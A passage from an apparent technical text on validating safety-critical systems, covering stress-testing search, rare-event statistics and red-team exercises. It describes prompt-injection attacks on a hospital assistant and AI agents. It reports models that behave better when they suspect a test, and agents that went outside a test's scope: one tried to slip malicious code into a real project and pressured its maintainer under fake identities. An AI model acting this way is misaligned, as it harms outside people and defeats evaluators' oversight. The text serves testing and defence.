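- ln p(x | s) at every other step, where p(x | s) is the probability of that disturbance in that state.

The logarithm penalises improbable disturbances. A disturbance with a probability of 0.5 lowers the total by 0.7 points, and one with a probability of 0.001 lowers it by 6.9. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most probable one has the highest total.

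The penalty for a miss has to be large enough that the opponent scores better by causing a collision. Suppose that R_E is 0 and that the opponent loses 60 points for the manoeuvres needed to cause a collision. If it loses only 20 points for ordinary flying and 30 for the resulting miss, a total of 50, it does better by flying normally. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) avoids this in its version of the ACAS X problem by using an infinite penalty for a run without a failure.

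Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as compiled software, so they could not read its internal state or use the gradient-based attacks that work on image models. Their opponent instead chose seeds, the numbers that determine what a random-number generator produces. Replaying the same seeds returns the simulator to the same moment, from which the opponent can try something else. At each moment it picked the seed with the highest value of

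Q + c · √(ln N / m)

where Q is the average total reward that followed this seed so far, N is the number of visits to this moment, and m is the number of times the opponent has tried the seed. The second term favours seeds it has seldom tried, and c sets how strongly.

The team started from 100 realistic two-aircraft encounters and simulated each one 2,000 times. The search found a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, in 18 of the encounters. It also found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, each simulated 1,000 times. Plain random sampling of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time.

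Some of the failures were useful to the developers. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to react, so one began its climb from below the other. In some three-aircraft encounters, ACAS X gave all three the same climb rate, and they converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

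The 18% is the share of encounters in which the search found a failure, not the risk of a collision. In nearly six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of 0.017%, about 20% lower than that of the system it was to replace. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters.

### Other ways to search

| Method | How it chooses the next run | What it can miss |
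|---|---|---|
| Random search | Draws disturbances as often as they occur in use | Almost any rare failure |
| Optimisation | Changes the settings to reduce a safety margin, such as the distance to another car | Likely failures that are less severe than the worst one |
| Combination testing | Covers every pair, or every triple, of conditions | Failures that need more conditions at once, or exact timing |
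| Boundary search | Closes in on the point where passing turns into failing | Failures on the side it assumes to be safe |
| AST | Learns which sequences of disturbances lead to likely failures | Failures unlike those it has already found |

Combination testing covers interactions between faults, which varying the severity of one fault at a time leaves out. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) gives the example of changing an image's contrast, scale and blur, each with six levels, which makes 6³ = 216 possible tests. Thirty-six tests are enough to cover every pair of levels from two different changes. With the levels numbered 0 to 5, the tester can use every combination of contrast level a and scale level b, and set the blur level to the remainder when a + b is divided by 6. Any two levels then determine the third, so every pair appears once. Such a set, called a covering array, can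 still miss a failure that needs one particular combination of all three levels.

Arif and colleagues try to predict the missing results. If a model is right on 90% of images after one change, 80% after another and 70% after a third, and the effects are independent, it should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% after all three. But such changes often interact, so the team trained a statistical model on tests with one or two changes and used it to predict the results of tests with three or four. In five image and language tasks, its error in predicting the average score was less than 7%, and it needed 60–80% fewer runs of the tested model. Its prediction for the worst combination could still be badly wrong, even if its prediction of the average is good.

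For an example of boundary search, suppose a car stops in time for a pedestrian who steps out 40 metres ahead but not for one who steps out 20 metres ahead. The tester tries 30 metres, then keeps halving whichever interval contains the change from pass to fail. After six runs, the interval is 20/2⁶ metres wide, or about 30 centimetres.

This works only if there is a single boundary, so that a car that copes at 30 metres also copes at 35. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) concludes that driving systems generally do not behave this way, so a system that passes a critical test may still fail a less critical one. Testers should therefore also try some random points on the supposedly safe side.

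### Failures of a commercial truck planner

Most early AST studies of driving used simple driver models. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied AST to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Torc Robotics, an autonomous-trucking company, supported the work and employs three of the researchers.

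In the simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck while the opponent adds errors to the car's position as the truck perceives it. The team assumed that these errors were normally distributed, with a standard deviation along the road of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the car, or 2 metres for a car 50 metres ahead.

The team compared AST with random sampling and with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). DiFS trains a generative model on patterns of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and repeats the process. AST and DiFS each had 1,000 training runs before the runs in the table.

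| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors in those collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |

These percentages are not crash rates for the truck on the road. AST found by far the most collisions, but they required much less probable errors. If the runs were equally long, the difference of about 1,380 in log-probability means that a typical AST failure was about 10⁶⁰⁰ times less probable than a typical DiFS failure. AST is supposed to find the most likely failure, but the failures it found here were far from the most likely. The reward may be part of the reason. In the main experiments, it deducted at least 5,000 points for a run without a collision, so a run with very improbable errors could still score better if it ended in a crash. The simulator also limited how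 long the team could train.

A collision found by a search does not always mean that the software made a mistake. DiFS found nine collisions, and in four of them the truck physically could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

To help engineers find causes, the team used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in data. It reduced 300 AST failures to three typical error patterns. Replaying these patterns caused collisions in every scenario the team tried. Errors in the distance along the road mattered more than sideways errors.

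Sitorus and colleagues used a different method to avoid far-fetched failures when they tested a ship's collision-avoidance system. Their opponent steered several other ships, but could change their routes only at certain points and lost reward for abrupt turns. These limits make the encounters look more realistic. However, the tester cannot use the penalty to judge which of two smooth routes is more common at sea, because it is not a probability.

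### The rule of three

Random sampling found no collisions in Warner and colleagues' 2,000 runs, and unlike the 94.6% from AST, this result does limit how probable a collision can be. If each run fails with probability P and the runs are independent, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − P)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of P at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − P)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − P) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

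For small P, ln(1 − P) is close to −P, so

P ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 2,000 clean runs support a failure rate below 0.15% in that scene with those errors, while 1,000 would support only a rate below 0.3%. A system that fails once in 400 runs on average has an 8% chance of completing 1,000 without a failure. With one failure in n runs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two it rises to about 6.3/n.

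The rule also assumes that the tester would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If a driving simulation records only collisions, a run in which the car passes ten centimetres from a cyclist counts as free of failures.

In 2016, the US research organisation RAND published the best-known application of this reasoning to self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive

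3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so four million miles without an injury would show that the injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

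Real fleets are now approaching the first figure. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had in the same areas, or about three instead of 58. This is strong evidence about serious crashes as a group, but it does not complete RAND's test, which counts only deaths, assumes there are none, and uses a benchmark for all US roads. The evidence also comes from miles already driven among the public. For decisions before a release, Waymo relies on other methods and assesses each software version separately.

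### Importance sampling

A developer who wants to estimate a very small failure rate before release can use a simulator, but plain random sampling is slow there too. Its relative error is about

1 / √(n · P)

Estimating a failure rate of one in a million with a relative error of 10% requires 100 million runs. At one second per run, that takes more than three years.

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects for it. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the procedure for crash rates. The tester starts from the natural distribution p(x), chooses a more dangerous distribution q(x), draws n cases from q and simulates them. The estimated failure rate is

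P̂ = (1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if case i ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The ratio p/q is the weight. If a condition is 500 times as common in the simulator as on the road, each crash that involves it counts for only 1/500 as much.

Suppose that a car crashes only when a pedestrian steps out and the camera freezes at the same moment. If each happens independently on one trip in 1,000, the true crash rate is one in a million. The tester makes each happen in half of the simulated trips, so that a quarter of the trips have both. The weight of each crash is

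(0.001/0.5) × (0.001/0.5) = 4 × 10⁻⁶

In 300 trips, the tester should see about 75 crashes, which gives an estimate of 75 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ / 300, or one in a million. The relative error is 10%, the same as with 100 million ordinary trips.

The method can also give a precise but wrong answer. Suppose the car also crashes when a white lorry crosses its path in low sun, which happens on two trips in a million. The true crash rate is then three in a million. If the tester has not thought of this and leaves lorries and sun at their natural rates, the chance of seeing such a crash in 300 trips is about 0.06%. The estimate will almost certainly still be about one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%. If the chosen distribution never includes low sun, no number of runs will correct the estimate.

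A sampling distribution therefore has to cover every way the system can fail. Testers can search for failure modes first, but relying on AST for this is risky because it tends to settle on one pattern. Warner and colleagues found more varied failures with DiFS. Mixing in some ordinary random runs ensures that every natural condition can still be sampled, though an unknown rare failure remains hard to find.

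### Accelerated vehicle tests

Long simulations also make the estimate less reliable, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps. If altering each step multiplies the average squared weight by 1.1, altering 100 steps multiplies it by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. A few runs with huge weights then dominate the estimate.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues started with data on natural driving and trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations for the car under test, while keeping the estimated crash rate correct on average. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for vehicle testing, the team filtered the training data to remove the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keep the moments that demand action, such as when another driver runs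 a red light.

Liu's poster on the project puts the efficiency gain at 10³ to 10⁵. A gain of 10⁴ would reduce 100 million runs to 10,000. The team also drove a real car running the Autoware driving software on highway and urban test tracks, adding virtual traffic through augmented reality.

Another approach, subset simulation, splits a rare failure into a series of more common events. A tester might first find runs in which two cars come within 20 metres of each other, then vary these to find runs within 10 metres, and continue until some end in a crash. If there are six stages and one run in ten passes each stage, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the runs were independent, estimating this probability with a relative error of 10% would take about 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 altogether. In practice the runs within a stage resemble each other, so the tester needs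 more.

*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with importance sampling for systems that can fail in several different ways. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already used similar techniques to test driving systems, but struggled when scenarios had many variables. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guaranteed error bound for a finite number of samples, whereas many earlier guarantees hold only as the number of samples approaches infinity. The bound covers sampling error, but still depends on the simulator and p(x) being right.

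### What can invalidate the estimate

In the example of the pedestrian and the camera, the tester assumed that the camera freezes on one trip in 1,000. If it freezes on one in 200, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, however many runs the tester makes. The camera freezing and the pedestrian stepping out may also be connected. For example, cold rain might make the camera freeze and also make people hurry across the road. If a pedestrian therefore steps out on one in 100 of the trips with a frozen camera, the crash rate is ten times the estimate.

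Errors may also persist for longer than the model allows. Warner and colleagues scored the error at each step as if it were independent of the one before. Under that assumption, an error that stays more than one standard deviation to the left for 20 steps in a row has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, but a badly mounted sensor could produce such an error on every trip. The team found that a leftward bias was necessary to cause the cut-in collision, so some failures that looked almost impossible might be fairly common in a miscalibrated truck.

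The team treated its error distribution as an upper limit instead of measuring a real sensor's errors, and argued that a truck whose sensors stay within that limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This is a sensible way to write a specification, but it assumes that smaller errors are never more dangerous than larger ones. There is evidence that driving systems can pass a hard test and fail an easier one, which is a reason to test smaller errors too.

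A simulator can also make a system look worse than it is. In some of the ACAS X failures, one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards the other. Real pilots receive a traffic alert before ACAS X tells them what to do, which makes such blunders less likely. The simulator did not include these alerts, so Lee and colleagues concluded that the failures were even rarer than their model predicted.

Repeated runs of similar scenes contain less information than their number suggests. If a tester makes m runs from each scene and their results have a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth roughly

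n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 runs from ten scenes and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 20. If all 1,000 are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 14% instead of 0.3%.

Changes to the software cause a similar loss of evidence. If a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, but spreads them equally over ten software versions, the latest version has only 27.5 million miles of its own. That is enough to show only that its death rate is less than ten times the human rate. Counting the earlier miles is reasonable only if the developer can show that the changes did not make the car more dangerous.

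Repeating a test after each change also makes it easier to pass by luck. A system that fails in 0.3% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. If a team makes ten changes that don't affect the failure rate and repeats the test with new random runs each time, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the team reuses the same runs, it may fit the software to them. The team should keep a fresh set of runs for the final version and report every attempt.

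A search can also be used to find what a change has made worse. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side and rewarded the search algorithm when one system failed and the other did not. Starting from 2,700 encounters, they found 28 flight paths on which ACAS X had a near-collision and the older system did not, and 39 on which the reverse happened. The results showed the developers where ACAS X was weaker, even though it was safer overall. For example, ACAS X tends to warn later, which avoids needless alarms but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

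### Checking a simulator against physical tests

To check a simulator, testers carry out the same manoeuvres in it and on a test track:

1. Choose the physical tests in advance, and set some aside that nobody uses to tune the simulator.
2. Repeat each physical test several times, because real results vary.
3. Enter the measured starting conditions, such as speed and road grip, into the simulator.
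4. Compare the sensor readings, the vehicle's movements and the final outcome separately. A simulated camera that detects too late and simulated brakes that are too strong can together give the right stopping distance.
5. Record the conditions in which the simulator and the track agree, and do not rely on the simulator outside them.

Suppose a car stops in 38.0 metres on average in ten track tests, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and in 37.2 metres in the simulator. The standard error of the track average is 0.5/√10, or 0.16 metres, so the difference of 0.8 metres is very unlikely to be chance. If the simulated car stops half a metre short of a pedestrian, the real car would probably hit the pedestrian, though the difference hardly matters if the simulated car stops ten metres short. To allow for the 0.8 metres and two standard deviations of normal variation, the tester should count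 a simulated stop as a pass only if the car has at least 1.8 metres to spare.

Overall agreement can be misleading here, as average accuracy can. The table gives invented results for 50 scenarios run both ways.

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in the simulator | 40 | 1 |
| Fails in the simulator | 3 | 6 |

The simulator and the track tests agree in 92% of scenarios, but the simulator missed one of the seven failures seen on the track. With so few failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share it misses is about 52%. To show that the simulator detects failures reliably, the team would need many more track failures, which are hard to collect because a good system rarely fails.

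Feng and colleagues put a real car among virtual traffic, so they did not have to simulate its tyres, brakes and steering. The behaviour of the other drivers is still simulated, and such a trial does not show whether the car's cameras would detect real vehicles in the same places. Testing that requires real objects and real weather. In the image tests, synthetic fog matched real fog only weakly, which shows how much a simulated camera can differ from a real one.

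Searches for failures move towards extreme situations, where nobody may have compared the simulator with reality. A search may therefore find a collision that happens only because of a flaw in the simulator. Warner and colleagues did not study how their simulator differs from real driving, so the collisions they found are best treated as candidates for further testing. A team can rerun a sample of such cases on a track, with soft dummies in place of people and cars. A failure by the real vehicle would confirm a fault. If the vehicle does not fail, the team should find out why before trusting the simulator's other results, including runs without failures.

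## Red-team exercises

A red team can try attacks that a search program can't, because the program can change only what its simulator contains. For example, the program can make a simulated car cut in front of a truck, but it can't telephone the control room and pretend to be the truck's mechanic. Members of a red team can do this, and they can also invent attacks that nobody has programmed, exploit gaps between departments, and put pressure on the people who operate the system.

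Suppose a hospital uses a language model to read patients' messages and draft prescription renewals, which a pharmacist approves. An automated test might send the model thousands of messages containing false claims. A red team might notice that receptionists copy some messages into the patient's chart, where the model treats them as doctors' notes. One member could send a false claim to reception just before a shift ends, and another could phone the pharmacist to complain about the delay. Separate tests of the model, the receptionists and the pharmacist would probably miss this attack.

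### Planning an exercise

The table shows how the hospital might plan the exercise.

| Decision | Plan for the prescription assistant |
|---|---|
| Objective | Get a pharmacist to approve a drug that the patient's record rules out |
| Independence | The team does not report to the developer or to the manager in charge of the launch |
| Access | A patient's account, without a staff password or a copy of the model |
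| Permitted actions | False messages and phone calls to staff who have agreed to take part, but no threats |
| Conditions | A normal workload, on a day that the staff do not know in advance |
| Safety limits | Fictional patients, a copy of the pharmacy system that cannot dispense drugs, and an observer who can stop the exercise |
| Log | Every attempt, including failures, with the time, the software version and the staff's actions |
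| Harm grades | A scale from inconvenience to death, agreed before the exercise |
| Repair and retest | The same team tries the original attack and new variants on the repaired system |

A narrow objective makes it easy to agree on whether the team succeeded. It can also cause the team to overlook other dangers, so members should report any they notice outside the objective.

The threat model determines how much access the red team gets. Extra access saves the team weeks of learning how the system works, but it also makes attacks easier than they would be for a real opponent. The team should therefore record which facts an attack relied on and how an outsider could learn them.

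Pressure on staff is realistic only if they don't know which calls are false. They are more likely to admit mistakes if the log identifies them by role and managers promise not to punish anyone.

The team should grade harm separately from the difficulty of the attack. If it multiplies the two into one score, a flaw that could kill a patient but takes a stolen password to exploit may get the same score as a nuisance that anyone can cause, although the hospital would handle them very differently.

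### Writing a finding that someone can act on

A medical director needs to know what could happen to a patient and what the choices are, so a finding like "The assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection" is of little use. A more useful version might look like this.

| Part of the finding | Example |
|---|---|
| Result | A pharmacist approved penicillin for a fictional patient with a recorded penicillin allergy |
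| Who could cause it | Anyone who can send a message to reception |
| Weakness | The assistant cannot distinguish a patient's claim in the chart from a doctor's note |
| Frequency in the exercise | The assistant drafted the prescription in 7 of 20 attempts, and pharmacists approved 3 of those 7 |
| Worst plausible harm | A fatal allergic reaction |
| Detection | No automatic alarm; four times, the pharmacist checked the allergy list and refused |
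| Repair | The chart now labels patients' claims, and the assistant may not use them to override an allergy |
| Retest | No success in 20 attempts with the original message, one in 20 with new wording |
| Decision needed | Launch with a compulsory allergy check by the pharmacist, or wait for a better repair |

The exact wording of the attack should go in a restricted annex. Engineers need it to reproduce the problem, but other people could use it to carry out the attack.

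The retest result matters because a repair may block only the message the team happened to use. Without the attempts with new wording, the director would have read that the problem was solved.

### The Pentagon's exercise in military medicine

The US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office sponsored a crowdsourced red-teaming trial of language models for two possible uses in military medicine: summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reports that over 200 people compared three popular models. The participants included clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, ran the exercise.

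Clinicians are a sensible choice for this task. Security specialists may know more ways to manipulate a chatbot, but they are less likely to notice when a fluent summary leaves out an important drug.

The participants produced more than 800 findings, which officials called "potential vulnerabilities and biases", according to Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025). CDO Magazine's headline, *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), omits the word "potential". A finding is a report that something looks wrong, and someone still has to check it, merge it with duplicates and judge the harm.

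Even if all 800 findings were confirmed as faults, calculating a failure rate would require the number of conversations. The rate would be one finding per five conversations if there were 4,000, or one per hundred if there were 80,000. Neither would be the error rate in a clinic, because the participants were trying to cause errors. The total, about four findings per participant, would probably have been higher with more people or more time. Comparing the three models by number of findings would also require allowing for how long people spent on each.

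CDO Magazine reported that the department expected the exercise to yield benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and tools. This is a good use of the findings because the department could test every vendor on the same cases and calculate a rate for each vendor. The cases would become less useful once vendors had trained on them.

A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the trial was "complementary" to efforts to speed up the department's adoption of generative AI. The same office was responsible for both. Having an outside nonprofit run the exercise makes it more independent, but someone without a stake in fast adoption should also decide which problems must be fixed.

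### A competition to attack AI agents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger exercise that recorded failed attempts as well as successful ones. It was a public competition, with $40,000 in prizes, to attack AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending emails or changing files. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

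The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which an agent carries out an ordinary task and reads an email, web page or file that the attacker partly controls. To succeed, the attacker usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide it from the user. In one scenario, the attacker had to make an assistant looking for urgent emails mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program checked the agent's actions, and a second automated judge scored its reply from 0 to 10.

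Some of the models' developers helped design the scenarios, which weakens the exercise's independence. To prevent participants from favouring particular models, the organisers gave each model a random name that differed for each participant. Most models faced 130 to 160 attackers.

The table compares the models with the highest and lowest success rates. The scenario counts leave out four scenarios from a trial round. For the last row, the team reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition against every model that could process them.

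| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 19,600 | about 12,000 |
| Successful attempts | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 37 of 37 | 13 of 37 |
| Success rate of the rerun attacks | 45% | 2.5% |

Claude looks 17 times as safe as Gemini by successful attempts, but less than three times as safe by the number of scenarios in which an attempt succeeded. The number of scenarios is more relevant when an opponent can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. But it also tends to rise with the number of attempts, and Gemini received over 60% more attempts than Claude.

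The reruns are a fairer comparison because they used the same attacks on every model, but most of those attacks had originally worked on weaker models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had originally worked on Claude worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A tester who collects attacks on a weak model and tries them on a strong one will therefore tend to overestimate the strong model's safety.

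The requirement to hide the action also affects the results. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the criteria for concealment in roughly half of those. In a hospital, the 16% would be more relevant, because a wrong drug order is dangerous even if the assistant mentions it.

These percentages don't predict how often attacks would succeed in real use, because the participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote their text and knew exactly which action to cause. A real attacker would have to guess or find out. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Attacks over several turns could succeed more often. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the competition's forerunner, gives an example in which a user persuaded an assistant over several messages to disclose another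 patient's medical records.

In the reruns, many attacks failed even on the model they had originally beaten, though for the Claude and GPT models at least half worked again. A single failed attempt after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked. If the repair had done nothing, an attack that works half the time would still fail a single retest 50% of the time, but it would fail five in a row only 3% of the time.

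### When a team finds nothing

A red team may find nothing because the system is safe, or because the team lacked skill or time. Suppose that half of all systems of a certain kind have a serious flaw. A strong team finds it 90% of the time and a weak team 20% of the time. If the strong team finds nothing, the chance that the system has the flaw is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

If the weak team finds nothing, the chance is still 44%, hardly lower than before the exercise.

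A few participants can account for much of the skill in a red-team exercise. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. In four of the groups, a single participant wrote every attack. The largest group contained 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. If its author had not taken part, some of those models might have looked safer.

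Organisers can measure a team's skill by planting known faults in the system without telling the team. If the team finds a share d of the planted faults and also finds k real ones, the estimated number of real faults is

N ≈ k / d

A team that finds 8 of 10 planted faults and 12 real ones has probably missed about three real faults, since 12 / 0.8 = 15. This estimate assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. They are often easier, because someone had to think of them, and the estimate is then too low. The organisers also have to remove every planted fault afterwards.

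Two independent teams make an estimate possible without planted faults. If one team finds n₁ faults, the other finds n₂, and m faults appear on both lists, then

N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

If one team finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, with ten found by both, the estimated total is 30. The teams have found 25 different faults between them, so about five remain undiscovered. If both teams tend to find the same easy faults, the number of shared faults, m, will be too large and the estimate too low. Using teams with different backgrounds, such as clinicians and security specialists, reduces this problem.

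Comparisons between systems or versions also need to keep people, hours, access and computing power fixed. In the agent competition, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. A competition twice as long would probably have produced about twice as many successes against the same models. For red teams that use their own AI agents, computing power can matter as much as hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in its summary that raising the limit on computing power changes an agent's measured abilities.

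Red teams can also measure the effort needed for the first success. AISI's red team looked for "universal jailbreaks", general ways around a model's safety rules. The UK government reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time the team needed rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. This measure is easier to interpret than a count of findings, but it depends on the attack methods available at the time. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems, so defences that once took hours to break may now take less effort.

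Regular red-team exercises are necessary. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber-security agency, recommends them for AI agents. ASD (2026) also advises organisations to give agents more autonomy only as confidence in them grows.

### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts a system's behaviour in use only if the system behaves the same way in both. Some recent models recognise tests and act on that knowledge. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5.

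The more often a model suspects it is being tested, the less evidence the test provides about how it behaves when it doesn't. If the model suspects a test in 900 of 1,000 cases, only the other 100 provide this evidence. Even if it didn't fail in any of those 100, that would only suggest a failure rate below about 3%, and those cases may not be typical.

Suppose that this model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. The measured rate is then

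0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

In actual use, the rate is 9.1% if the model suspects a test in only 10% of cases. More test cases of the same kind would make the 1.9% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 9.1%.

A small experiment suggests that such differences can occur. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), also on LessWrong, describes a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when an added line stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others. Telling a model that it is being tested may also affect it differently than its own suspicion would.

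Developers could run this kind of comparison on a larger scale. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, or in which direction.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse, if it decides that its victims are not real. The test could then overstate the danger in use. To find out whether suspicion improves or worsens behaviour, testers can run the same task with and without the clues that reveal a test, and compare the results with records of actual use.

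Removing every clue from a test environment is difficult. In 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in an isolated test environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

### Keeping an exercise within its limits

Believing that a test is only a simulation can be dangerous when the test is connected to the outside world. In July 2026, AISI gave AI agents the cyber-security task of finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It ran the task 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

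In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
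| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count for its model, nine in 43 runs. The runs took place under unusual conditions, with the developer's cyber safeguards switched off, so the 21% rate does not apply to public use.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, as a human attacker would, so they did not break out of an isolated environment. Their instructions did not forbid deceiving people or using the internet for other purposes. In some runs, an error in the task description led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. That error cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed.

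The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. No monitor had been tracking the agents' actions in real time.

AISI researchers later replayed the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. This advice is sound for safety decisions, because a model that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation could do the same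 harm in real use.

A test environment that is wrongly believed to be isolated is also dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

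Finding such incidents afterwards is hard. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found all four known incidents again, but no others as serious. The known incidents served as a check on the scan, much like planted faults, but four are too few for a strong conclusion. A scan that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time.

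A written instruction to stay within bounds is therefore not enough. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limited permissions, passwords and keys that soon expire, and rehearsals of the emergency shutdown. Testers can also use fault injection to check the containment before the exercise. They can try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment, or plant a harmless out-of-bounds action and measure how long the monitor takes to stop it.

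After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and revised how it designs tests, and was resuming most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had also promised to check that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

Tighter containment can make a test less realistic and easier for a model to recognise. An agent that cannot reach any of the internet has a strong clue that it is in a test. Testers can reduce this problem by supplying the closed network with copies of the websites and software that the task requires.

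## How test results become civil authorisations

A red team's report or a simulated failure rate does not settle whether the public should be exposed to the system. Turning a test result into that decision takes five steps:

1. The testers report the result, its uncertainty and the conditions in which they obtained it.
2. They compare it with the acceptance criterion.
3. The developer uses it as evidence in an assurance case.
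4. The developer and a reviewer estimate the residual risk.
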